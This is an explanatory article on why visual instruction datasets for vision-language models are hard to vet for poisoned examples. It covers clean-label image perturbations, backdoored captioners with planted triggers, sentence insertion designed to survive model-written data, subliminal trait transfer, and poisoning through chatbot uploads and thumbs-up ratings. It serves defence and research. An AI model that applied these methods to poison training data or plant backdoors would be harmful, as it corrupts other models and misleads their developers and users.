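# Why Multimodal Instruction Datasets Are Hard to Vet for Poisoned Examples

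## What a visual instruction example is, and what makes one poisoned

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Developers usually build one by combining an existing image model with an existing language model, then training the combination on many worked examples of the behaviour they want. This training is called visual instruction tuning. Each worked example, or visual instruction example, consists of an image, a question or instruction about it, and the answer the model should learn to give. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of VLMs, describes such an example as an image-instruction-response triple.

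Developers collect these examples from public datasets, the web and other people, and they can't check every source. Data poisoning exploits that. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The attacker changes the finished model's behavior only by supplying records that the developer trains on. Vetting a dataset means looking for such records before training starts.

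### One training record

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) prints some of the training data built for an attack on vision-language models. In one record, the image is a photograph of a wooden table with a bowl of avocados, tomatoes and zucchini, a sandwich, a cup and a bottle. Because the dataset consists of image descriptions, the instruction is a request to describe the picture. The answer calls the food a healthy meal and says that the vegetables provide fibre, vitamins and amino acids and that the sandwich provides protein.

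Nothing in that record is false, and it is poisoned anyway. To see how, follow the photograph through the model. The vision encoder, often a version of CLIP (a model that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors), turns the photograph into a set of vectors. A small connecting layer, the connector, converts those vectors into the form that the language model accepts. The language model takes them in together with the instruction and assigns a probability to each next word of the answer. Training then nudges the weights so that the recorded answer becomes more probable. For an image x, an instruction q and an answer with words t₁, t₂ and so on, the quantity that training pushes down is

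loss = −Σₖ log p(tₖ | C(F(x)), q, t₁ … tₖ₋₁)

where F is the vision encoder, C is the connector and p is the language model's probability. The pixels enter this formula only through F(x). If two photographs produce the same vectors, training treats them as the same photograph, however different they look to a person. Xu and colleagues altered the pixels of the meal photo so that its vectors came out close to those of junk food, which in their image collection meant hamburgers and fries. The language model therefore gets burger-like vectors alongside text about a nutritious meal, and learns to connect the two.

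The attack depends on the encoder F staying fixed. In visual instruction tuning, developers typically freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only the connector, the language model or both. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) does this with 665,000 examples. The official fine-tuning recipe for LLaVA, a widely copied open VLM, also freezes the encoder. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) follows that recipe for its attack and fine-tunes the language model with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices in place of the full weights.

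Some developers don't freeze the encoder, though. *Circle-RoPE* (2025) calls freezing standard practice but reports comparable or slightly better scores without it. *FineViT* (2026) found that a frozen encoder suffices for general tasks, while chart reading and locating objects gained most from training the encoder too. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes the published comparisons for VLMs as mixed. All of these measured accuracy, so they don't settle how unfreezing would affect a poisoned example. Unfreezing seems likely to help the defender somewhat, because an attacker who knows that a developer will use a frozen public encoder can download it and compute F(x) for any image in advance. If the encoder changes during training, those values will be off by some amount.

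### Kinds of poisoned example

A poisoned example is a training record that someone has added or altered to make the trained model behave as they want. The meal photo is one because its maker wants a VLM that praises junk food. When Xu and colleagues asked a model trained on such records whether a hamburger and fries were healthy, it answered yes and described fresh vegetables.

Any ordinary picture of a burger would make that model misbehave. A backdoored model shows the implanted behaviour only when the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a square of white pixels. A VLM with this backdoor might describe photographs correctly unless they have that square in the corner. *CBV* (2026), a backdoor attack on VLMs, likewise aims for normal output on clean images and the attacker's output on triggered ones. Backdoors are hard for a developer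 to find by testing the finished model, since only the attacker knows which trigger to try.

Poisons also differ in whether the text matches the image. In a dirty-label poison, the two don't match, as when someone labels an ordinary photograph of a statue "cat". In a clean-label poison, the text matches what a person sees and the harm comes from small pixel changes, as with the meal photo. The literature uses "clean-label" in two senses. Vassilev and colleagues use it for attacks in which the attacker doesn't control the labels. Xu and colleagues use it for poisons whose text is true of the image, even though the attacker writes that text. The second sense is more useful here because vetting concerns the record, regardless of who wrote it. It also applies to preference data, in which annotators mark the better of two answers. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack in which every such mark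 remains correct under human inspection.

Developers now often run scraped images through a captioner, a VLM that writes descriptions for training data. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) point out that this makes dirty-label attacks harder, because the captioner replaces the planted caption with a correct one. They get around this with adversarial mislabelling, which alters the image so that the captioner itself writes the false text. For example, they changed the pixels in pictures of statues until captioners described cats.

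In both attacks, the changes must be too small to notice, and the perturbation budget limits their size. A digital photograph usually stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The budget is the largest change the attacker allows to any of these numbers, written as a fraction of the full range. Xu and colleagues used 8/255, so a red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Wu and colleagues used 16/255 by default. In symbols, ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, ε is the budget and the bars with the infinity sign mean the largest single difference. Within this limit, an attacker may change every pixel in the image, in whatever pattern shifts the encoder's vectors furthest towards the target.

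The meal photo and the statue photo make good test cases for any check, because they fail to line up in opposite ways.

| | What a person sees | What the encoder's vectors resemble | What the text describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meal photo (clean-label poison) | A bowl of avocados, tomatoes and zucchini beside a sandwich | A hamburger and fries | A healthy meal with fibre, vitamins and protein |
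| Statue photo (adversarial mislabelling) | A statue | A cat | A cat |

The text paired with the meal photo matches what a person sees in the photo but not how the encoder represents it, while the reverse is true of the statue photo.

The middle column applies to the encoder the attacker targeted. Another encoder may produce vectors closer to what a person sees, although Xu and colleagues found that poisons made with one VLM generally still worked on another, but less well.

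Wu and colleagues trained text-to-image models, which draw pictures from captions, on records like the statue photo. Those models learned to draw statues when asked for a cat. They did not train VLMs on these records, but by the reasoning above, the effect on a VLM should depend on its encoder. If the encoder still gives the altered picture statue-like vectors, the VLM learns to call statues cats. If the VLM shares the captioner's encoder, it gets cat-like vectors with a caption about a cat, and probably learns little that is false.

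### Poisoned and merely wrong

Whether an example is poisoned depends on why it is in the dataset and what a model will do after training on it. Neither is visible in the record, so vetting takes more than searching for mistakes, which a careful person can often find by comparing the picture with its text.

The meal photo has an accurate caption but teaches something false. A captioner can also write a wrong caption by honest mistake, such as labeling a distant dog on a hillside "sheep". A curator who removes only wrong pairs would discard the dog photo and keep the meal photo. In *TraceGuard*, a method for filtering poisons out of image-text data, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe quality and malicious influence as "different targets". Vassilev and colleagues likewise exclude inaccuracy without an adversary from the scope of their taxonomy.

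The statue photo is both wrong and planted. To someone who looks only at the picture and the caption, it appears to be the same kind of mistake as the dog on the hillside. A search for mistakes could remove it, but whoever ran the search would have no reason to suspect an attack or to look harder at other examples from the same source.

The trained model's behavior doesn't settle whether its data was poisoned either. One of Xu and colleagues' tasks was to make a VLM describe video games as good for children's physical health, but a model they had trained only on clean data already did so for about half of the test images. Vassilev and colleagues report a result that backdoors can't be distinguished from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. For example, if a stock agency stamps its logo on every picture and writes a cheerful caption for each,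 a model may learn to respond cheerfully whenever the logo appears, so the logo acts as a trigger even though no attacker planted it.

A single poisoned record rarely achieves much in a large dataset. Xu and colleagues needed a few dozen among 3,500 clean ones. Li and colleagues build their method on this, arguing that a small set of poisoned records must together strongly influence training for the attack to work. So it often makes more sense to ask whether a group of records is poisoned than whether a single record is.

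### Scoring a check

A check can be judged by its recall, which is the share of poisoned examples it removes, and its false positive rate, which is the share of clean examples it removes by mistake. Suppose an attacker adds 50 poisoned examples to 3,500 clean ones. A check with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would remove 45 poisoned examples and 175 clean ones, and miss 5 poisoned examples. About four in five of the examples it removes would be clean, which is one reason Li and colleagues warn against taking removal as proof that a contributor meant harm.

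Even a low false positive rate removes many good examples from a large dataset. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) draws on two image instruction sets of about 22 million and 24 million examples, so a 5% false positive rate would remove about 2.3 million good ones. A filter with high recall may also fail to stop an attack. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, filtering removed more than nine in ten poisons, but the attack succeeded as often as before. That test used a model that learns to match images with captions, not a VLM.

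### Three ways to vet an example

The most obvious way to vet a record is to have a person or a model look at the image, read the text, and judge whether each is acceptable and whether they match. The meal photo passes any human check because its text is correct. A person would quickly reject the statue photo, but Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone will look at it, since captioners process millions of images and checking their output by hand is impractical. An automated judge can check all of them, but the encoder it uses matters a good deal.

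A developer can also compare the record with the rest of the dataset. The meal photo looks fine alone, but its image vectors may be close to those of burgers while its text vectors are close to those of salad descriptions. Li and colleagues measure this kind of mismatch. Developers can also search for near-copies of an image. *FineVision* (2025), an open collection of VLM training data, already controls for near-duplicates, though to improve data quality rather than security. Vassilev and colleagues note that filtering training data works better when the attacker controls a large fraction of it, and less well against stealthy attacks. Comparison can also flag harmless examples, since a rare but honest picture looks unusual too.

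The remaining approach is to check where a record came from rather than what it contains. Vassilev and colleagues list access controls, records of a dataset's provenance, and integrity attestation, which lets a developer confirm that a file hasn't changed since somebody vouched for it. These checks don't examine the image, so no pattern of pixels can fool them. But they verify only the source, and even a careful supplier may have unknowingly scraped a poisoned image before signing for it.

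Origins also become harder to trace as datasets absorb one another. *FineVision* merges more than 200 public sources into one conversational format, and *LLaVA-OneVision-2* then includes *FineVision* along with instruction data inherited unchanged from an earlier project, so the person who first uploaded a photograph may be several steps away from anyone who trains on it. Even a clear origin may not help. The attacker in *CBV* publishes the poisoned dataset on a public repository, so a developer who looks up its source will find the attacker's own page.

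## How the data are made and where a poison can enter

Models now write most of the text in visual instruction data. Which attacks can reach that text depends on whether the model was given the image itself or only notes about it. Early developers gave the model notes, and most have since switched to images.

### Text written without the image

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) set the early pattern in *Visual Instruction Tuning* when they built LLaVA. They started from COCO, a public collection of photos that already had captions and boxes marking the position of each object. One photo, of people loading luggage into a car in an underground garage, had five one-sentence captions and a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "backpack" and four coordinates. Liu and colleagues gave the captions and boxes to a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text and asked it for a conversation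 about the photo, a detailed description, and a harder question with a reasoned answer (for this photo, what challenges the people face). Apart from the existing captions and boxes, people wrote only a few sample outputs of each kind. This produced 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions.

GPT-4 wrote the text from only the captions and bounding boxes, so changing an image's pixels could not alter the text. A false caption could, because GPT-4 had no way to check it. If a caption called a statue a cat, GPT-4 would presumably write a conversation, a description and a reasoned answer about a cat.

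The model still trained on the pixels, so this pipeline was open to clean-label poisons. It made them easier in one respect, because the attacker would not have had to write any text. Suppose an attacker had slipped the meal photo into the collection before anyone captioned it. People would have described the vegetables and the sandwich truthfully, GPT-4 would have expanded their captions into dialogues, and the encoder would have produced vectors like those of a burger photo. However, the answers might have praised the food less than the ones Xu and colleagues wrote for their attack.

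LLaVA also had an earlier training stage, in which Liu and colleagues trained only the connector. They took 595,000 captioned images from CC3M, a public dataset, and paired each image with a request to describe it. They used the original caption as the answer, so a mismatched caption would have gone into training word for word.

### Text written from the image

A generator that works from captions and bounding boxes can only write about what they describe. Later in 2023, *To See is to Believe* used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and prompted it for questions that a person with only a text description of the picture could not answer accurately. Because the model now writes the text from the image itself, an attacker who changes the image may also change the text.

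Developers soon began using proprietary models to generate seed data for open ones. According to *FineVision*, the makers of ShareGPT4V used GPT-4V to write 100,000 captions, then their own captioner to write 1.2 million. The makers of a later set, MAmmoTH-VL-Instruct, generated about 12 million examples with open models. *Penguin-VL* (2026) describes a current pipeline for images and video. Its developers collect material from many sources, discard blurred, tiny or corrupted images, group the rest by CLIP vectors, and keep the images in each group that are furthest apart. They then use captioning models to describe what is left, and for video they derive question-answer pairs from those descriptions. *Instruction Mining From Images* (2026) describes a smaller pipeline, in which a 7-billion-parameter VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, generates both the questions and the answers for existing images. A second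 model scores the results, and only high-scoring ones remain.

In the selection step of *Penguin-VL*, an image's pixels also affect whether it is kept. The method favours spread, so an altered image might be more likely to stay if its CLIP vectors are far from its neighbours', though nobody seems to have tested this.

*FineVision* is the largest of these collections whose makers describe their checks in detail. It has 24.3 million samples, 17.3 million images and 88.9 million question-answer turns, and about 8.4 million of the samples contain no image. Its answers come from many sources. People annotated the Vision-Flan subset, GPT-4V wrote the answers in others, and a multimodal model captioned a subset of about 1.06 million images from the web-scraped LAION-5B collection, with help from object detectors, text readers and depth estimators.

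The checks were extensive for the field. For every source, a reviewer approved the conversion plan, looked at a trial run and read a random sample of the output. Scripts dropped unreadable images and cleaned up malformed text. Two models then scored every turn from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The relevance and formatting scores were based on the question and answer, the visual dependency score on the question alone, and the fourth score on a comparison of the image with the question. None of the four prompts included both the image and the answer, so the statue photo could score well on all four even if it came with a request to describe the picture and a fluent answer about a cat.

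*FineVision* did not use the scores to remove anything either, because training only on high-scoring turns generally failed to improve performance. It released the full collection with the scores attached, which was sensible for quality but leaves the vetting to whoever downloads the data.

### What re-captioning does to a poison

Wu and colleagues surveyed how often developers of text-to-image models re-caption scraped images, which means replacing the original captions with ones written by a VLM. Ten of the thirteen models they surveyed had usable documentation. Nine of those ten used images from the internet, and every documented model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 used captions from a VLM. The developers other than OpenAI and Google all used captioners that anyone can download.

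Re-captioning overwrites dirty-label poisons, but Wu and colleagues argue that it leaves clean-label ones untouched, because the perturbation targets the image generator's features and the captioner still describes the picture correctly. This does not always hold for a VLM, because the meal photo targets a vision encoder and the captioner may use the same one. In that case the captioner would probably describe a hamburger and fries, the new text would match the image's vectors, and a model with the same encoder would learn little that is false. If the captioner uses a different encoder and describes a healthy meal, the poison survives, although the attacker's lines about vitamins and fibre are replaced. Re-captioning with an unrelated encoder is therefore the worse choice against the meal photo, even though it is the better one against the statue photo.

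Some pipelines keep the original captions. When *FineVision* adds a captioning dataset, it pairs each caption with a randomly chosen request, such as "Describe this image", and leaves the caption unchanged, so a planted caption would survive.

Re-captioning also adds errors. Ananth, Liu and Cai (2026) measured this in *VIVECaption*, using frames from an animated short film captioned for text-to-image training. One VLM listed the characters in each frame and passed the list to a second VLM, which wrote the caption. Before any tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version of the first model missed or invented an average of 0.87 characters per frame. Training it on a small hand-labelled set reduced this to 0.21. The rate may be lower for ordinary photographs, since a film with its own cast is a hard case for an untuned model. Still, most of the mismatches a defender finds in re-captioned data will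 be accidental. Using two models also gives an attacker two targets, since the second model relies on the first one's list.

### Entry points

The table lists each stage at which someone outside the project can influence a record. The last column refers to the three ways of vetting a record: judging it on its own, comparing it with others, and checking its origin.

| Stage | What the attacker must control | What remains in the final record | Which vetting could find it |
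| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source image | A picture that the dataset builder will collect, through an upload or a web address whose content the attacker can swap | Altered pixels, beside text that a person or model wrote about them | Judging can expose the statue photo if the judge's encoder differs from the captioner's. Comparison may expose the meal photo. Origin helps if the record keeps the address |
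| Existing caption | The caption or web text that accompanies a picture | The planted text, or nothing if the developer re-captions | Judging, when the text is false |
| Captioner | The weights that a team downloads, or some of the captioner's own training data | Tainted text, usually beside unaltered pixels | Judging finds false statements. Comparison finds a repeated phrase or slant. Origin finds every other record from the same captioner, if the record names it |
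| Generator | Its weights, its training data or its prompt | Tainted questions and answers, possibly based on a sound caption | As for the captioner. Where someone kept the caption, comparing it with the answers also helps |
| Human annotator | An account on the annotation project | The annotator's text, and an identifier if the project stores one | Judging, when the text is false. Comparison of one annotator's work with the others' |
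| Merging | A public dataset that others will include, or the account that hosts one | The whole poisoned record, often with the name of its subset | Origin leads to the publisher, who may be the attacker. Comparison between subsets may help |

An attacker at the first, second or fifth stage affects the records they touch, but one at the captioner or generator stage can affect records made from pictures they have never seen.

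### A poisoned captioner

An attacker can get a poisoned captioner into someone else's pipeline in two ways. The simpler way is to build one and give it away. In *Phantasia* (2026), the attacker fine-tunes a VLM on equal numbers of clean examples and poisoned counterparts, then distributes the model to users. This takes little compute. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports training a backdoored model with 3,000 image-text pairs at about 8 minutes per pass through the data on one graphics card, without using the data the victim would later train or test on. The other way is to poison data that someone else uses to train a captioner. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* assumes that the attacker can contribute only a small number of image-caption pairs and has no control over training.

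In either case, the captioner has to write tainted text while it processes a developer's images. Most backdoored models won't, because their triggers rarely appear in photographs nobody has tampered with, so the training data would be clean.

The best measurement of how much poison passes from a model into the data it generates comes from text-only models. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned language models and had them answer ordinary questions. Fewer than 0.1% of the answers contained the poison, even when the attack on the model had worked well. To explain this, they checked more than 4.3 million questions from public datasets and found that at most 0.24% were relevant to the subject of a given poison. If the attack makes a model praise one politician, for example, the praise will appear only in answers to questions about that politician. Raising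 the share of poison in the model's training data doesn't help the attacker much, because somebody else chooses the questions.

Captioners may be less well protected because their inputs are images, and when developers scrape images from the web, an attacker can supply some of them. With the backdoor from *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, the attacker can choose a caption after the captioner is trained, use a public vision encoder to compute a faint noise pattern that represents it, and add the pattern to the top-left corner of any picture. The poisoned captioner then writes something close to the chosen caption. The experiments tested this on captioning photos and did not include training a second model on the captions. But an attacker who posted such pictures where scrapers would find them could in principle control the training text for each one.

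An attacker can also choose a trigger that appears in ordinary pictures. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) uses an object, such as a surfboard. During poisoning, a small classifier estimates how strongly each training image shows the object, and the attacker taints the caption only when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The finished model adds the attacker's phrase to captions of surfboard pictures and describes other pictures normally. The attacker doesn't have to alter or upload any pictures for the taint to spread, because people already post plenty of surfing photos. If the model captioned 1.2 million images and one in 500 showed a surfboard, it would taint about 2,400 records. Those would include nearly every surfboard picture in the batch, leaving few clean examples to counteract them.

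The phrase in that demonstration was "bad model with backdoor injection", which a simple text search would find. A real attacker would pick something less conspicuous, such as a brand name or a mild claim that surfing is dangerous.

The poison in the meal photo could spread in a similar way. A VLM that has learned from such photos to praise the nutritional value of hamburgers might do so when captioning ordinary pictures of them. The new records would contain a different type of poison, with unaltered pixels and false text. A check for image tampering would find nothing, but a competent reader who compared picture and text might notice the problem. This is a prediction from how the attack works, and the result for text-only models suggests that the effect would stay confined to captions about food.

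### Poisons built to spread

Liang and colleagues went on to design an attack that does survive model-written data. Instead of adding separate poisoned examples, they insert the attacker's sentence into otherwise normal answers, so that the first model learns to produce it in reply to all sorts of questions. The position matters. They look for a phrase that is common in the dataset but that many different words can follow, because a model has no strong expectation of what comes next and an inserted sentence meets little competition. Their score for a phrase is

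S = log N(phrase) − log N(phrase with its most frequent continuation)

where N counts appearances in the dataset. If a phrase appears 10,000 times and its most frequent continuation follows it 200 times, the score is about 3.9 (using natural logarithms). If the same continuation follows it 9,500 times, the score is about 0.05. After choosing the position, the attacker either puts the sentence in quotation marks or has a language model write linking text around it.

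This raised the attack's success on second-generation models to about the first-generation level, while slightly reducing its success on the first generation. The work covered only text-only language models, so it applies fairly directly to the third of *FineVision* that has no images. Whether it carries over to captioners is untested, but captions tend to be formulaic, and an opening like "The image features" can be followed by almost anything, so suitable positions should be easy to find. Inserted sentences are visible, so a check that compares records would have a reasonable chance of finding the same claim in thousands of unrelated captions.

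Sometimes a poisoned example contains nothing a reviewer could notice. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) fine-tuned a VLM (the teacher) to prefer pictures of one animal, such as an otter. They then had it do an unrelated task, which was to count the coloured shapes in a computer-drawn image and write eight two-digit numbers from a range that depended on the count (between 25 and 49 for four shapes). They kept an answer only if the count, the format and every number were correct, and checked that no animal names appeared. Then they trained a second VLM (the student) only on these images and numbers. For comparison, they trained another student on the same images with numbers from a teacher that had no preference.

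When shown six animal pictures and asked to choose one, students of the biased teachers picked the target animal more often than the comparison students did, by up to about 10 percentage points. More training examples could strengthen the effect, which varied widely with the animal, the model and how the teacher chose its numbers. The biased students' explanations of their choices also shared more words and phrases with their teachers' explanations.

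Hatami and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of the models' weights. Teacher and student both start from the same weights θ₀. Fine-tuning moves the teacher a distance ε in some direction Δ, and training on the numbers moves the student by a small step δ. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

If the student's step points even slightly in the teacher's direction, δ · Δ is positive, and the whole expression is negative for a small enough step. The student then moves closer to the teacher and picks up some of its preference. This explains how the transfer can happen but doesn't prove that it must.

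The trait transfer also depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which uses one 8-billion-parameter VLM as the base for all its teachers and students, states that a student with a different base does not pick up the trait. This limits an attacker, but developers do use captioners from the same family as the model they are training. For instance, a team that fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the data from *Instruction Mining From Images* would be training a model on its own base model's output. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also notes that a teacher can acquire a trait from a system prompt, an instruction placed before every input, so an attacker might not need access to the generator's weights.

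An animal preference is harmless, and the students here trained only on the teacher's output, whereas real datasets mix many writers. The effect on a mixed dataset is unknown and probably smaller. But the data are still hard to vet. Every record is correct, so checking records one at a time finds nothing. A reviewer comparing records would have to notice a slight pattern in random-looking numbers, with no clean version from the same teacher for reference. Hatami and colleagues conclude that checking the data may not be enough and that developers should also test the student after training. Before training, it would help to know which model wrote the numbers and where that model came from.

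### How the record of origin gets lost

By the time they train, developers often no longer know whether the writer of an example had the image. The prompts are part of the reason. Liu and colleagues asked their text-only generator to answer as if it could see the image, and *To See is to Believe* told its generator not to mention captions or boxes as the source of what it wrote. Both instructions improve the training data, since a chatbot should talk about the picture and not about coordinates, but they also mean that nobody can tell from the finished text whether its writer had the image.

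Generating many questions from each image makes it even harder to trace an answer to its source. *FineVision* includes 12.3 million turns about 1.74 million pictures from Objects365, a collection used to train object detectors, or about seven turns per picture. Another subset has more than 20 million turns about 157,000 charts. If one box label is wrong, every question derived from it may be wrong, and a reviewer who finds one bad answer needs to know which label it came from to find the others. Grouping questions about the same image into one conversation can also put turns from different writers into a single record.

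After merging, often only the name of its source subset shows where a record came from. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), a benchmark for automated data selection, stores the widely used LLaVA-1.5 training mixture as 665,298 rows with three columns: the images, the text and the name of the source subset. No column records the web address of an image, the person who uploaded it or the model that wrote the answer. Someone who finds a poisoned row can discard its whole subset or search the subset by other means, but can't identify the same contributor's other rows.

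*FineVision* does better than most datasets by keeping original sources in its metadata where they are available. It draws on dataset hubs, code repositories, project websites and links to institutional or personal cloud storage. One subset of 113,000 CAPTCHA images comes from an individual's page on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. Nothing suggests that any of this is malicious, but a collector who works this way would have little reason to refuse the kind of dataset that the attacker in *CBV* publishes, whose poisoned images look natural and whose captions are all unchanged. Anyone who controls a personal storage folder can also replace its files after others have linked to it.

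Datasets can be nested several levels deep. *FineVision*, for example, has a subset called "vizwiz(mathv360k)". VizWiz consists of questions that blind people asked about pictures. MathV360K includes part of VizWiz, and *FineVision* took that part from MathV360K. Each project may have checked the data it received, but a check at one level can't restore information that an earlier level dropped. Sometimes information is lost through deliberate tidying, as when the *FineVision* team found three variants of one diagram dataset online and merged them into a single subset.

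Re-captioning can remove a poisoned caption, but it also removes evidence of the attack. If the scraped caption is "cat" and the captioner describes a statue, the mismatch might be an attempted dirty-label attack, and other images from that website would be worth checking. A developer who overwrites the caption is safe from that record but learns nothing about its source. Keeping both captions would take little extra space, because text is much smaller than images.

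A project can preserve the history of its data if it plans to. *Instruction Mining From Images* made traceability an explicit aim and generates its text in a single pass with one named model, so a developer can connect each answer to the image and model behind it. However, its images come from The Cauldron, which merged more than 50 earlier datasets, and tracing an image further back depends on the records kept with those datasets.

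## User-uploaded images and conversation logs as training data

A company that runs a chatbot has a source of images that other dataset builders lack. Its users upload photographs and ask questions about them, and its model answers, so each exchange already contains the image, instruction and response that make up a visual instruction example. The company may know which account sent the image, but it didn't choose the image, the question or the person.

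### What the providers may use

The four large consumer providers all reserve the right to train on at least some of what people upload. OpenAI lists images and files among the content it may use to improve its models, depending on a user's settings. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, sharing is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. People who use ChatGPT without signing in have to switch it off in their browser if they don't want to share.

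Anthropic says users choose whether to allow training on their data. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), new users pick a setting when they sign up, and existing users had to pick one to keep using Claude after 8 October 2025. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since the policy permits training unless the user disables the setting. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the permission covers the whole conversation "along with any content", which presumably includes uploaded images.

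While a setting called Keep Activity is on, Google saves photos with the chat and may train generative models on the photos (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026). According to an earlier version of the notice (Google, 2024), the equivalent setting was on by default for adults.

Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's interactions with its AI features. According to TechRadar's *Your Ray-Ban smart glasses photos are helping to train Meta AI*, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the training data can include images and videos shared with its assistant. Meta said in *Privacy Matters* (2023) that it does not train on private posts, or on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with the AI.

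| Provider | Images in ordinary consumer chats | What the provider excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | May train on them unless the user switches sharing off | Temporary chats. Business, education and API accounts, by default |
| Anthropic | May train on them if the training setting is on | Incognito chats. Commercial, education, government and API use. Files in connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies them into the chat |
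| Google | May train on them while Keep Activity is on | Temporary chats. Live video and screen sharing, by default |
| Meta | May train on images that people share with its AI features | Private posts, and private messages that nobody shares with the AI |

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can override these choices. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows training on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out. If someone with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google may use the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists feedback as a separate ground for using a conversation. An attacker can therefore submit a particular conversation for training by rating it.

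These policies cover what the companies may do, so they don't show how often the companies train on uploaded photos or who selects them.

Some conversation logs are public, such as VisionArena, which was released in December 2024 and contains about 230,000 conversations between some 73,000 people and 45 VLMs. The conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors question chatbots and vote on the answers. About 30,000 of them compare two models and include a vote. Before releasing data like this, a publisher would want to remove indecent images and personal details, but a poisoned photo of a meal that contains neither would pass both checks.

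### Why uploads are hard to control

A chatbot user sends a picture straight to the company and writes the question that goes with it, whereas someone who poisons web data has to guess which pictures a scraper will collect. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence for text chatbots, lists attackers who pose as normal users among the ways to poison a model that learns from recent conversations. There are too many users to screen by hand. Meta AI alone had more than 500 million monthly users in late 2024, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024).

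Accounts are also easy to replace. Someone who deletes a ChatGPT account can generally register again with the same phone number after 30 days, unless OpenAI had disabled the account for breaking its rules. An attacker whom OpenAI never noticed could therefore keep opening new accounts.

Privacy commitments restrict what companies can inspect. OpenAI limits staff access to a few purposes, such as investigating abuse and improving models, and logs every access. Anthropic lets a small number of people involved in training see the data, and filters or obscures sensitive details. These protections are good for users, but they mean fewer people look at the images.

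Retention rules also affect investigations. If a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for legal or security reasons. An attacker could wait for a training run and then delete the conversation. A developer who noticed strange model behaviour months later might find the training record but not the log it came from.

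User-uploaded images usually have no trusted original to compare against. If a scraped picture looks suspicious, a developer may find another copy online and subtract one from the other to reveal the perturbation. But a photograph that a user took yesterday may exist nowhere else, and without a second copy, a change of 8/255 per pixel is hard to tell apart from camera noise or compression artifacts.

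### From an upload to a training record

If an attacker uploads the meal photo and asks whether the lunch is healthy, and the chatbot's encoder is close to the one the attacker targeted, the chatbot will probably reply that burgers and fries are high in fat. Training on that reply would teach little that is false, as with captions from a captioner that shares the encoder.

The attacker needs text about a healthy meal and can word the question to help elicit it, for example, "This is my avocado, tomato and courgette bowl with a sandwich. What makes it nutritious?" The model may accept the description and write about fibre and vitamins. A thumbs-up then marks the answer as good.

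The provider could also produce the poison by correcting its own model. Google has human reviewers who judge whether answers are inaccurate and suggest better ones. If the model described an altered image of a salad and a sandwich as burgers, a careful reviewer would reject the answer and write a true description. That would pair the altered pixels with text about a healthy meal, which is the combination Xu and colleagues built by hand. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it follows from how their attack works.

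The image, the words and the rating matter at different points along the way.

| Step | User's image | User's words | User's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model answers | Determines the vectors it receives | Can tell the model what the picture supposedly shows | None yet |
| The provider selects conversations | May affect selection, if the provider sorts by image | May affect selection by topic | Can release a chat from an opted-out account, or draw a reviewer's attention |
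| The provider trains on the logged answer | Goes into the record | Go into the record, and have already shaped the answer | Matters only if the provider filters by it |
| The provider has a person or newer model rewrite the answer | Goes into the record | Go into the record | May be the reason for the rewrite |
| The provider trains on ratings | Goes into the record | Go into the record | Becomes the signal that the model learns from |

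The pixels always reach the record, although the provider may resize or compress them first. The attacker's main disadvantage is that the large providers don't publish their vision encoders. An attacker would have to prepare the photo against a public encoder and hope that the effect carries over to the provider's. Xu and colleagues found that it carries over less well between different models.

### Poisoning through ratings alone

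*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can poison a text-only language model without writing any of the answers. The attacker only chooses the prompts and rates the responses the model writes.

The attacker has to get the model to produce the false statement some of the time. If the model never does, the attacker has nothing to upvote, and if it always does, an upvote can't make the statement more likely. In one experiment, the attacker told the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, reply either that a "wag" is an African jungle animal or that no such species exists. The attacker upvoted the first reply and downvoted the second. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials, so the prompting works on a strong model, though the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the results.

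They trained mainly on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using a method called KTO that learns from single upvotes and downvotes. For a prompt x and response y, it minimises

loss = 1 − σ(f · β · (r − z₀)), where r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

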